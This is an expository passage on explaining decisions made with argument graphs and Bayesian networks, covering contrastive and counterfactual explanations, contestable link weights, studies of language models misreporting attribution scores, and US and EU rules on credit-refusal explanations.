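In a small textbook network called ASIA, both tuberculosis and lung cancer can cause an abnormal chest X-ray. With the network's usual probabilities, a patient has a 5.5% chance of lung cancer before any tests. Ruling out tuberculosis leaves this at 5.5%, because the two diseases are independent. An abnormal X-ray raises it to about 49%. Ruling out tuberculosis after an abnormal X-ray raises it further, to about 53%, because that removes one of the other explanations for the X-ray. So ruling out tuberculosis can be evidence of lung cancer or not,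 depending on whether the doctor has seen the X-ray.

*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) proposed a way to extract arguments from a Bayesian network and to decide when a complex argument can be split into simpler ones. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further and tested it on people. A *factor argument* is a chain or web of steps that leads from the observed evidence to the fact in question. At each step, the program calculates how much the evidence so far should change the odds of the next fact.

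To decide whether to present two pieces of evidence separately, the program compares their joint effect with the product of their separate effects. If these values are close, it gives each piece its own argument. Otherwise, it keeps them together. The program measures an argument's strength as the logarithm of its effect on the odds, so multiplying effects is the same as adding strengths. The comparison therefore tests whether the two arguments' strengths can be added.

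For the ASIA patient, the program keeps the two findings together. In its explanation, the abnormal X-ray first makes "tuberculosis or cancer" strongly more likely. This, together with the absence of tuberculosis, then makes lung cancer strongly more likely.

In a study with medical users, people rated these explanations as significantly more useful for understanding the network's reasoning than those of an existing method. These ratings are again opinions, not a test of understanding. Sevilla and colleagues also acknowledge that they calculate each step with a heuristic, so the resulting numbers approximate the network's own. With an argument graph, a program can apply the same test exactly by deleting two reasons at once and comparing the effect with the sum of their removal scores.

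### Saying "these two together"

Words have an advantage over bars when reasons interact. "Either of these reasons would almost have been enough by itself" describes the stolen card and the cardholder's denial better than two bars of 0.045 or two of 0.2475. The buyer who changed her story would immediately understand "either statement would have helped you more without the other", while two negative bars would mislead her.

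A chart can also show an interaction if it has a bar for the pair. Three bars of 0.045, 0.045 and 0.495 show the interaction in the stolen card example quite well. But a reader has to know that the third bar is not the sum of the others, and the chart becomes unreadable if it has a bar for every pair. For the buyer abroad, whose fraud score rises and then falls, a curve is probably clearer than either bars or a sentence. Sevilla and colleagues compared one explanation method with another, not text with charts, so their study does not show which format people understand better.

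The sentence also has to come from a calculation, because the links would be the same whether the two supporters each had a strength of 0.1 or 0.9.

A dialogue that gives one reason at a time can hide an interaction. Suppose the customer asks whether the payment would have gone through if the card had not been listed as stolen. The program deletes that reason, gets a strength of 0.95, and truthfully answers no. The customer then asks the same about the cardholder's denial, and the answer is again no. Without both reasons, the strength would have been 0.5 and the system would have approved the payment, but the customer could naturally conclude from the two answers that neither reason mattered. To prevent this, the program should record which reasons the customer has asked about and test them together before it answers the second question. It can then reply, "Not by itself, but without both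 of these reasons the payment would have gone through."

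## Answering "why this rather than that?" and "what would change it?"

A customer who hears that the payment would have gone through if neither reason had applied learns what would change the decision. Many people want to know this more than they want a ranking of the reasons. Others want to know why the system reached its conclusion rather than an alternative they had in mind. A program can calculate answers to both questions that leave out much of the graph.

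### Scoring the gap between two conclusions

In September 2026, Yin and colleagues proposed contrastive scores for graphs with two or more topic arguments. An ordinary attribution score measures what a reason did to one conclusion, while a contrastive score measures what it did to the gap between two:

contrastive score of X for A over B = X's score for A − X's score for B

The scores on the right can be removal, gradient or Shapley scores. A positive result means that X favours A over B.

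Their simplest example has three conclusions (zebra, horse and tiger) and two facts about an animal (it has stripes and it is a herbivore). Every base score is 0.5. Both facts support "zebra". Being a herbivore supports "horse" and attacks "tiger", and having stripes does the reverse. Under DF-QuAD, these links give the published strengths. "Zebra" has a support total of 0.75 and a strength of 0.875, while "horse" and "tiger" stay at 0.5 because their support and attack totals are equal.

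| Facts in the graph | Zebra | Horse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Herbivore only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Stripes only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Deleting the stripes closes the gap completely, so their contrastive removal score is 0.375. Deleting "herbivore" widens the gap from 0.375 to 0.5, so its score is −0.125. The answer to "why a zebra and not a horse?" is therefore that the animal has stripes. The ordinary removal scores for "zebra" don't distinguish the two facts, because both are 0.125. If the user asks "why a zebra and not a tiger?", the two contrastive scores swap and the answer is that the animal is a herbivore.

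Being a herbivore raised support for the zebra by 0.125 and for the horse by 0.25, because the stripes had already supplied some of the zebra's support. The score is negative because the zebra gained less than the horse, so an explanation should not imply that being a herbivore counted against the zebra.

A hospital might compare 30 treatments, which make 435 pairs. A reason's score for A over C equals its score for A over B plus its score for B over C, so the program can score 29 neighbouring pairs and get the rest by addition. It could also calculate the reason's ordinary score for each treatment once, then subtract one score from another to compare any two treatments.

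Contrastive scores have the same weaknesses as the scores they come from. In one of the paper's examples, an argument has a contrastive gradient score and a contrastive Shapley score of 0.125 each, which suggests that it widens the gap, but deleting it increases the gap from 0.344 to 0.375. As with ordinary scores, only the removal version reliably predicts the effect of a deletion.

### A treatment and a biased classifier

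Yin and colleagues give a simplified healthcare example, not clinically validated, that links five symptoms to three diagnoses and three treatments. Antiviral therapy ranks first with a strength of 0.356, ahead of antibiotics at 0.237. Among the symptoms, a positive PCR test most strongly favours antivirals over antibiotics, because it supports the diagnosis of viral pneumonia and attacks the diagnosis of bacterial pneumonia.

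The contrast also changes which other reasons matter. Asthma counts against both treatments about equally, so its contrastive score is close to zero and the doctor can ignore it when choosing between them. A raised white blood cell count has little effect on the score for antivirals, but it is the symptom that most favours antibiotics over antivirals. A doctor who looked only at the scores for antivirals would miss the best reason for choosing antibiotics.

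The second example is a test for bias. The researchers took records of 5,278 defendants from COMPAS, a dataset of predicted reoffending risk, and altered the labels to bias a classifier. They changed the label of 70% of the African-American defendants labelled "low risk" to "medium", and of about 70% of those labelled "medium" to "high". They then trained a small neural network on the altered data and translated the network into an argument graph.

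For one African-American defendant whom the network rated "medium", race had an ordinary gradient score of −0.0175, the smallest in size of the eight inputs. When the score instead measured why the rating was "medium" rather than "low", race had the largest score, 0.2764. The ordinary score probably didn't reveal the bias because "medium" is the middle category, so the altered labels pushed some people into it and others out of it, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

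The researchers selected 141 similar cases because changing the defendant's race moved the prediction from "medium" to "low", and then scored that same contrast. Race had an average rank of 5.16 by ordinary scores and 2.62 by contrastive ones. This shows that contrastive scores can reveal a bias to someone who asks about the right pair. An auditor could also change the race and run the classifier again, as the researchers did to select the cases.

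Both conclusions have to be in the same graph. A customer who compares a blocked payment with one approved last week is comparing two graphs, and needs the kind of explanation that Kampik and colleagues developed for changes in ranking.

### What would get the loan approved

A contrastive score explains why one conclusion won, but not how to get a different result. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024) introduced *counterfactual explanations* for argument graphs in *CE-QArg*. These explanations keep the links unchanged and give new base scores that would bring the topic argument to a desired strength.

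In their example, a bank approves a loan if the claim "the loan should be approved" has a strength of at least 0.5. The claim's base score is also 0.5.

| Argument | Link | Base score | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| High salary | supports approval | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| High risk of layoffs | attacks "high salary" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Poor credit score | attacks approval | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Many late payments | supports "poor credit score" | 0.4 | 0.4 |

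Under DF-QuAD, approval has a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.76 − 0.09) = 0.165, so the bank refuses. The poor credit score has a Shapley score of −0.34, by far the largest in magnitude. The applicant now knows which factor counted most against approval, but not what change would be enough to reverse the decision.

Yin and colleagues distinguish three targets: hitting the desired strength exactly, getting close to it, and getting past it. A loan applicant needs only the last. Yin and colleagues also point out the trivial solution of setting the topic's base score to the desired strength and every other base score to zero. In the loan example, this means the bank would approve the loan if it ignored everything it knew about the applicant.

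To rule out such answers, a program needs to measure the size of each change. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, measure this by adding up how far each base score moves. Their *strength-change explanations* also let the user specify which arguments may change, and can show how to reach a particular order of several conclusions.

For the loan, no change to a single argument raises approval to 0.5. The most effective change, setting "poor credit score" to zero, raises it only to 0.345. The following three combinations of changes reach 0.5, assuming the bank's own starting point stays fixed.

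| Change | Salary | Layoffs | Poor credit | Late payments | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Clean credit record | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.908 |
| Better and safer job | 0.872 | 0.128 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.144 |
| New job, fewer late payments | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The clean credit record is the smallest possible change, but the applicant cannot undo late payments. A new job is a larger change by this measure and may be the only realistic one. The measure treats a change of 0.1 to one argument as equal to a change of 0.1 to any other, although the effort required may be completely different.

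Several changes can also be equally small. Kampik and colleagues give a credit example in which the desired effect can be achieved by raising one base score by 2, or by raising that score and another by 1 each. (The strength rule in this example doesn't cap values at 1.) Both changes total 2, so this measure provides no basis for mentioning one rather than the other.

### Searching for a change

Finding these combinations by hand is practical only for tiny graphs. The search that Kampik and colleagues use works as follows:

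1. Calculate all the strengths and measure how far the conclusions are from the desired order. Stop if they are already in that order.
2. Raise the base score of one changeable argument very slightly, recalculate and record whether the result improved. Restore the score and do the same for the next argument.
3. Move all the changeable base scores in the directions that helped, keeping them between 0 and 1.
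4. Repeat up to 100 times.

We can apply a simplified version to the loan, aiming for a strength of at least 0.5. In each round, we move every base score by half its gradient score.

| Round | Salary | Layoffs | Poor credit | Late payments | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.165 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.275 | 0.163 | 0.413 |
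| 3 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.066 | 0 | 0.639 |

The search succeeds after three rounds, but it changes the base scores of all four arguments by a total of 1.51, well above the minimum of 0.908. It stops at the first solution it finds and does not favour small changes or few of them. A program should therefore restore the original base scores one at a time after the search, keeping each restoration that leaves the loan approved. Here it can restore the scores for both the salary and the risk of layoffs. Approval is then 0.512, and the answer includes two arguments instead of four.

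### When the search fails

Sometimes no solution exists, as Kampik and colleagues prove for two simple cases. If the changeable arguments have no path to the conclusions, changing them does nothing. If two conclusions have the same attackers and supporters, and their own base scores are fixed, no change elsewhere can reverse their order.

The search cannot generally show that no solution exists. If it runs out of rounds, there may be no solution, or it may have stopped too early or got stuck. For a single conclusion, the program can often check directly. If each changeable argument can only help or only hurt, it can set them all to their most helpful extremes and calculate the conclusion's strength once. Suppose the loan applicant can change only their salary and their late payments. The highest strength they can reach is 0.35, so the bank should tell them that nothing within their control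 would have been enough.

Kampik and colleagues tested the search on random layered graphs in which each argument was linked to every argument in the next layer. The last layer held three or eight conclusions, which the search had to put in a given order. Each row covers 100 graphs, and the times are averages in seconds.

| Arguments | Conclusions | Only the first layer can change | Only the middle layers can change | Everything can change |
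|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3 | 0% (1.09) | 83% (0.28) | 100% (0.03) |
| 64 | 8 | 0% (7.46) | 33% (1.01) | 100% (0.11) |
| 99 | 3 | 3% (3.57) | 87% (0.70) | 100% (0.08) |
| 104 | 8 | 0% (3.99) | 24% (3.19) | 99% (0.40) |

Larger graphs usually took longer, but success depended much less on graph size than on the number of conclusions and which arguments could change. The near-perfect results in the last column are less impressive than they look because a solution always exists when everything can change. The program can then set the conclusions' own base scores directly.

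The column for the first layer is the most worrying, because changing those arguments almost never produced the desired order. They are the inputs, which in a fraud or loan decision would be the facts a customer might dispute. These graphs are a harsh test, since random links through several dense layers can easily cancel out an input's influence, and most customers want to reverse a single verdict rather than reorder eight conclusions. Still, a method that works only when the bank can adjust its intermediate judgements is of little use to an applicant.

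### Contesting the weight of a link

Someone may accept every reason in the graph and still object to how much one of them counts. *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) handles this by giving each link a weight from 0 to 1. Before applying the strength rule, the program multiplies each attacker's or supporter's strength by the weight of its link. A weight of 1 leaves the calculation unchanged, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as removing the link.

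In a film recommender, the base scores represent how credible the claims about a film are, and the weights represent how much the viewer cares about acting, themes or writing. A viewer who thinks the acting is good but doesn't care about it can lower the weight on acting without disputing the reviews.

The program can easily find out which results are possible. To get the highest strength, it sets all supports to 1 and all attacks to 0. To get the lowest, it sets the attacks on the topic to 1 and the supports for the topic to 0, then makes the attackers as strong as possible. In a graph without loops, every strength in between is also achievable.

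The paper's own example would fail this test. A film has a strength of about 0.83, and a viewer thinks it should be 0.3. The film's only attacker is a complaint about the writing, with a strength of 0.02, and its two supporters have strengths of only 0.168 and 0.121. Under the example's strength rule, no choice of weights can lower the film's strength below about 0.77, because most of it comes from the film's base score. To reach 0.3, the viewer would have to dispute that score or add a new objection.

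When the target is achievable, the search for new weights works much like the one for base scores. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports tests on random graphs. In sparse graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, the search always came within 0.01 of the target and took less than 1.5 seconds on average. It also always succeeded on dense graphs of up to 65 arguments and 904 links, where the average time reached 12.5 seconds. The search sometimes had to restart from different weights.

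These results are much better than those for base scores, but the task was easier because every weight could change, there was only one conclusion, and in the sparse graphs the target was always halfway between the lowest and highest achievable strengths.

A very small change to the link weights can also reverse a decision even though nobody should make that change. The bank would approve the loan if it cut the weight of the "poor credit score" attack from 1 to 0.118. This changes one number, whereas no change to a single base score was enough. But the bank would then treat bad credit as about an eighth as important as before, presumably for every applicant. A loan applicant can argue that the bank's weights are unfair but cannot choose them, whereas a viewer is entitled to set the weights in their own film recommender.

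### How much shorter the answer becomes

Comparing two conclusions shortens an explanation only when they share reasons that affect both about equally and so cancel out, as asthma does for the two treatments. In the 48-argument fraud graph, each argument has a single route to the topic, so "It is a fraud case" and "It is not a fraud case" share no reasons. Comparing them therefore doesn't change the size of the score for any of the 45 arguments below them.

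A counterfactual can be far shorter than the full dialogue. By the earlier calculation on that graph, the system would have opened an investigation if none of the six grounds for denying fraud had held. Saying so takes one sentence, or a few lines if the program names the six grounds, compared with 550 words for the dialogue. This is enough for someone who wants to know what would reverse the decision, but it leaves out the other 41 arguments, which someone would need to check whether the decision was reasonable.

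The answer is short only if few arguments have to change. In the random graphs with 59 arguments, successful searches that could change everything moved base scores by an average of 0.15 per argument. A list of all those changes would be about as long as the dialogue it was supposed to replace. Undoing unnecessary changes would shorten the list, but nobody has shown by how much on graphs of this size. The researchers have not yet tested contrastive scores or changes in link weights on users.

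Searching only for changes that a person can understand would also help. "Your poor credit score would have to count for 0.046 instead of 0.6" is precise but doesn't tell an applicant what to do. If the program tests only keeping or removing each fact, it can report that the bank would have approved the loan without the poor credit score and the late payments. Approval would then have a strength of 0.545.

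Conversation is useful here because the program has no information about what the applicant can change. It can suggest the shortest answer, ask whether that is possible, exclude whatever the applicant rules out and search again. If the applicant replies that the late payments really happened, the program would then suggest the new job.

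## Putting the ranked reasons into words

Once a program has calculated the scores, it can report them in a written notice, a chart or a conversation. The wording should only describe scores that already exist. Mistakes are still possible at this last step, because a human or machine writer can reverse a reason, swap two reasons or leave out the largest one.

### A notice for the fraud graph

A notice about the decision in the 48-argument fraud graph could read:

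> The system did not open a fraud investigation because this case scored 0.254, and an investigation requires a score above 0.5. All cases start at 0.5. Six grounds for thinking that the suspect was not fully responsible, such as age and negligence, lowered the score by 0.246. Disproving one of them would raise the score only to 0.258, and disproving all six would raise it to just above 0.5. Evidence that the legal elements of fraud are present raised the score by about 0.25, and evidence that they are absent lowered it by almost the same amount. The 39 arguments behind that evidence, which this notice does not list, together raised the score by 0.0005.

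This takes about 110 words, a fifth of the length of the full dialogue. The figures for the six grounds come from deleting each ground in turn, as before.

The last paragraph of the notice would be misleading without the one before it. A notice that named only the six grounds would leave out a net 0.0005 of the change, but it would omit two opposing bodies of evidence worth about 0.25 each, which together make up two thirds of the total influence on the score. A program should therefore report what it omits separately for each side. It could instead ignore the signs and give the share of the total influence that the text covers. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports that the factors mentioned in the system's written explanations cover 94% of the total attribution.

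### How language models misreport scores

A program can produce the notice above by filling names and numbers into a template of fixed sentences. Many developers prefer to give the scores to a language model, which writes more natural prose. Researchers have tested this with SHAP scores from machine-learning models, not with argument graphs, but the task is much the same. In both cases, the language model has to turn a table of reasons with positive and negative numbers into a paragraph.

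Much of this research uses measures from *How good is my story?* (2024). A second language model reads the paragraph and lists each reason it mentions, with its apparent rank, its direction and any value given for it. An ordinary program then compares this list with the original table. A *sign* error means the paragraph gives a reason the wrong direction, a *rank* error means it puts a reason in the wrong place in the order, and a *value* error means it misstates a fact about the person, such as describing a 24-month loan as a 48-month one.

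In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, work and education. Each model had to explain the three features with the largest scores.

| Model | Correct signs | Correct ranks | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
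| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

The smaller models got the direction of a reason wrong about a quarter of the time, even though the prompt gave them the sign. Newer models probably do better than any of these. But even at 98.6% accuracy, a lender that sends thousands of letters would make many mistakes. If errors are independent, about 4% of letters with three reasons would give the wrong direction for at least one of them.

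In 86% of the sign errors, the model presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but it sounds like a drawback, and GPT-4o mini described it as one every time. A proofreader relying on common sense would miss this kind of error because the false statement is more believable than the true one.

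Such errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women were twice as likely as men to have experience in this range. Mainly for this reason, the model correctly stated the direction of the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no such gaps.

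When the prompt included applicants' race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% of white applicants. The disclaimers used up part of a 250-word limit, so non-white applicants got less explanation of other factors. Withholding race from the prompt removed almost all of the disclaimers. A program that explains an argument graph should likewise give the language model writing the explanation only what it needs to describe the scored arguments.

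Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined a single credit explanation. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the system put the risk of default at 94%. The size of the loan was by far the largest reason, but the language model never mentioned it. Instead, it attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, all of which had *lowered* the risk. The model was very small, with 2.7 billion parameters, and one case doesn't show how often this happens. However, the prompt correctly indicated which factors raised or lowered the risk, so clear instructions did not prevent the error.

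Pratama and Tseng propose automatic checks that would have caught all of this. Every reason in the text must be on the list the program supplied, each reason's direction must match its score, and the largest reason must appear. If the text fails, the program sends a template instead. For an argument graph, we would also require every number in the text to match a calculated one.

### Longer lists are harder to keep in order

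In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had a language model write 100 explanations with four reasons each and another 100 with eight. Five other models then read each explanation, and the errors each model found guided two rounds of revision. The ranges below cover the five models.

| | Four reasons | Eight reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ranks at first | 85–91% | 66–78% |
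| Correct ranks after revision | 93–98% | 80–97% |
| Correct signs at first | 94–96% | 94–96% |
| Correct signs after revision | 98–100% | 97–99% |

Doubling the number of reasons barely affected the signs but made the ranks much worse. Part of this drop occurs because a rank counts as correct only if the reason is in exactly the right place, so moving the eighth reason to the top makes all eight ranks wrong. But a customer who reads that explanation will still dispute the wrong reason first.

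High accuracy for single items can hide a lot of faulty explanations. The original four-reason texts had about 90% of ranks, 96% of signs and 99% of values right, yet 31 of the 100 contained at least one error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the checking and rewriting, the number with errors fell from 30 to 3. (The starting count differs slightly because the checker did not read every text the same way each time.)

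He and Martens also tried adding a critic only to make the prose flow better. With that critic, 28 of the 100 explanations still had errors at the end. The critic suggested grouping all the favourable reasons together, which broke the order, and sometimes changing a reason's direction to fit common sense. Explanations therefore need to be checked again after they are edited for style.

Some of the remaining rank errors came from ambiguous wording. One explanation described the effects of two reasons as "slightly" and "minor", and the models could not reliably tell which was meant to be larger. People would have the same difficulty, because they interpret such words loosely. The problem went away when the writer used phrases such as "the second most impactful factor".

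Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, gave three language models a ranking of 24 credit features and asked them to return it as a plain list. In 3,000 attempts, the only error was one wrong feature name. Since the models could copy a long ranking almost perfectly, the errors that He and Martens found probably come from turning a ranking into connected prose. An explanation with many reasons should put them in a numbered list or table and explain only a few in prose.

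Geng and colleagues also asked the language models to pick the four most important features without seeing any scores. On average, between 6% and 23% of their choices were correct, depending on the language model and the credit model. Random choices of four from the 24 features would be about 17% correct. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to 18–52%. A more capable language model might guess better, but it would still be guessing, because an applicant's details do not show how a particular lender weighs them.

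### Text, charts or both

Most people who compare formats seem to like a chart with text next to it. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts gave their highest ratings to symptom plots combined with written summaries. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which users found a chart with a ChatGPT summary easier to understand than the chart alone. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), people rated both a radar chart and a list of contributing factors more useful than the raw output.

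Charts alone do not suit everyone. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should look like under EU data protection law. Some found the SHAP plots confusing, and one thought that "a plain written text" would probably be clearer to an average consumer.

These results are all opinions, so we can't tell from them whether readers got the order of the reasons right. Opinions can be a poor guide to performance. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 people preferred explanations in words to feature-importance maps and decision trees, and they did better on the task with words than with maps. But they made fewer consecutive mistakes with decision trees, the format they liked least, and those who preferred maps did not do best with maps.

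The closest evidence on ranking comes from research on charts in general. In 1984, William Cleveland and Robert McGill asked people to estimate how large one value was compared with another. People were most accurate when both values were positions on the same scale, as in a simple bar chart. They were less accurate with segments of stacked bars and angles in pie charts.

This suggests using plain bars that start from the same line, sorted by size, with the number printed next to each. The numbers matter most when two bars are almost the same length. The text can then add what bars show badly, such as the overlap between six grounds. A direct experiment would give people the same scores as text, as a chart and as both, and ask them to rank the reasons. Until someone runs one, the case for combining text and charts rests on preferences and on this older research.

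### Choosing the reasons for a credit refusal

US lenders have turned scores into short lists of reasons for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the lender's qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary sets no number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

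The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. In this invented example, the two methods give different main reasons.

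| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 85 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 35 | 40 |
| Card balances | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Income | 55 | 50 | 52 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the applicant loses the most points on time in the current job (25), followed by payment history (20). Compared with all applicants, they lose the most on payment history (45), followed by time in the current job (30). Both rankings are correct, but an applicant would probably respond to them differently.

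When a scoring system just adds up points, SHAP scores are these same gaps, and the choice of comparison group works the same way. For more complex systems, the choice of method matters too. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, another common method. Averaged over many applicants, the two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, so a short notice could depend heavily on which method the lender picked.

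When a lender uses an argument graph, removal scores compare an applicant with the same applicant minus one argument, not with other people. Suppose almost every applicant rents their home and renting counts against all of them. Renting could have a large removal score for one applicant, even though it leaves them no worse off than the average applicant. A lender therefore cannot assume that removal scores give results similar to the methods in the commentary, and should check this on past decisions.

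Removal scores understate overlapping reasons, so a lender that relies on them could also leave a principal reason out of the notice, which the commentary forbids. The lender can avoid this by using Shapley scores or by testing the overlapping reasons as a group.

The loan graph from the previous section shows a third problem. Deleting "poor credit score" would raise the strength of "the loan should be approved" by 0.38, from 0.165 to 0.545. But "poor credit score" is vague, and deleting the only fact under it, "many late payments", would raise approval by just 0.08. The remaining 0.30 comes from a base score with no reason recorded beneath it, so a notice that cited specific facts could explain only about a fifth of the effect. The lender would have to add the missing facts to the graph before it could explain the refusal properly.

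A lender's notice can comply with Regulation B without stating how much each reason counted. According to the commentary, it also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a little more. When a lender relies on a consumer's credit score, the notice must list, in order of importance, up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them.

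### What European law asks for

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on explanations of automated credit checks in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment of her finances. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

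The Court held that the company responsible must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. For an argument graph, this probably rules out sending the customer the DF-QuAD equations and the base scores. A dialogue that went through all 47 reasons might fail too.

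The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations described earlier. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. Unlike the GDPR right in the Austrian case, it does not require the decision to be automated, so it can help an applicant refused by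 a loan officer who followed a system's advice.

The customer whose payment was blocked is in a weaker position than the loan applicant. The AI Act's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. In the US, Regulation B generally does not treat a declined card payment at the point of sale as a refusal of credit. In the EU, this customer may still have a right under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated and affected them significantly.

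Lenders should check the dates and current wording of these rules. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, until December 2027 at the latest. In November 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues described Article 86 as a right that people have. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also proposed changes to Regulation B in November 2025, but these concerned its rules on discrimination, not the statement of reasons.

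### Testing the finished explanation

An explanation can meet the legal requirements and pass every automatic check and still confuse the person who reads it. The simplest way to find out is to show it to people who have not seen the graph and ask them three questions:

1. Which reason counted most?
2. Which of these two counted more? (Choose two with similar scores.)
3. What would have happened without this one?

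Deleting each reason in turn gives the correct answers for the loan. The poor credit score counted most, at 0.38. The risk of layoffs (0.105) counted slightly more than the late payments (0.08). Without the risk of layoffs, approval would have reached 0.27, and the bank would still have refused. Whether a reader can give these answers depends on how the bank presents the reasons.

| Explanation of the refusal | Largest reason | Layoffs or late payments | Without the risk of layoffs |
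|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasons in no stated order | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| The same reasons, ranked | Yes | Yes | Cannot tell |
| Bar chart of Shapley scores | Yes | Yes, with numbers on the bars | Cannot tell |
| Removal scores, with the result and the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third question is the hardest. Xuan and colleagues point out that someone can correctly identify which features mattered most and still draw the wrong conclusion about how to change the result. Readers should therefore be able to answer "cannot tell", and the team should count confident wrong answers separately, since those lead customers to dispute the wrong thing.

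A small group of readers is enough to reveal a serious problem. With two options, about half of all guesses will be right, so 12 correct answers out of 20 prove very little. Guessing would produce 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The team should include some pairs with equal scores, to see whether readers invent a difference. It should also include some decisions it knows are wrong, because fluent explanations made people more likely to accept bad advice in the loan trial by He and colleagues.

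The team can first run the same test on language models, at almost no cost. If several models give different orders for the reasons in a draft, the wording is probably unclear, and the team can fix it before asking people. Models can also get the order wrong when the text is clear, so they cannot replace human readers.

When reasons overlap, readers should also be asked what would happen if those reasons were removed together. In the earlier stolen-card example, a reader has understood the explanation only if they can predict that disproving one of the two reasons would leave the payment blocked and disproving both would release it.
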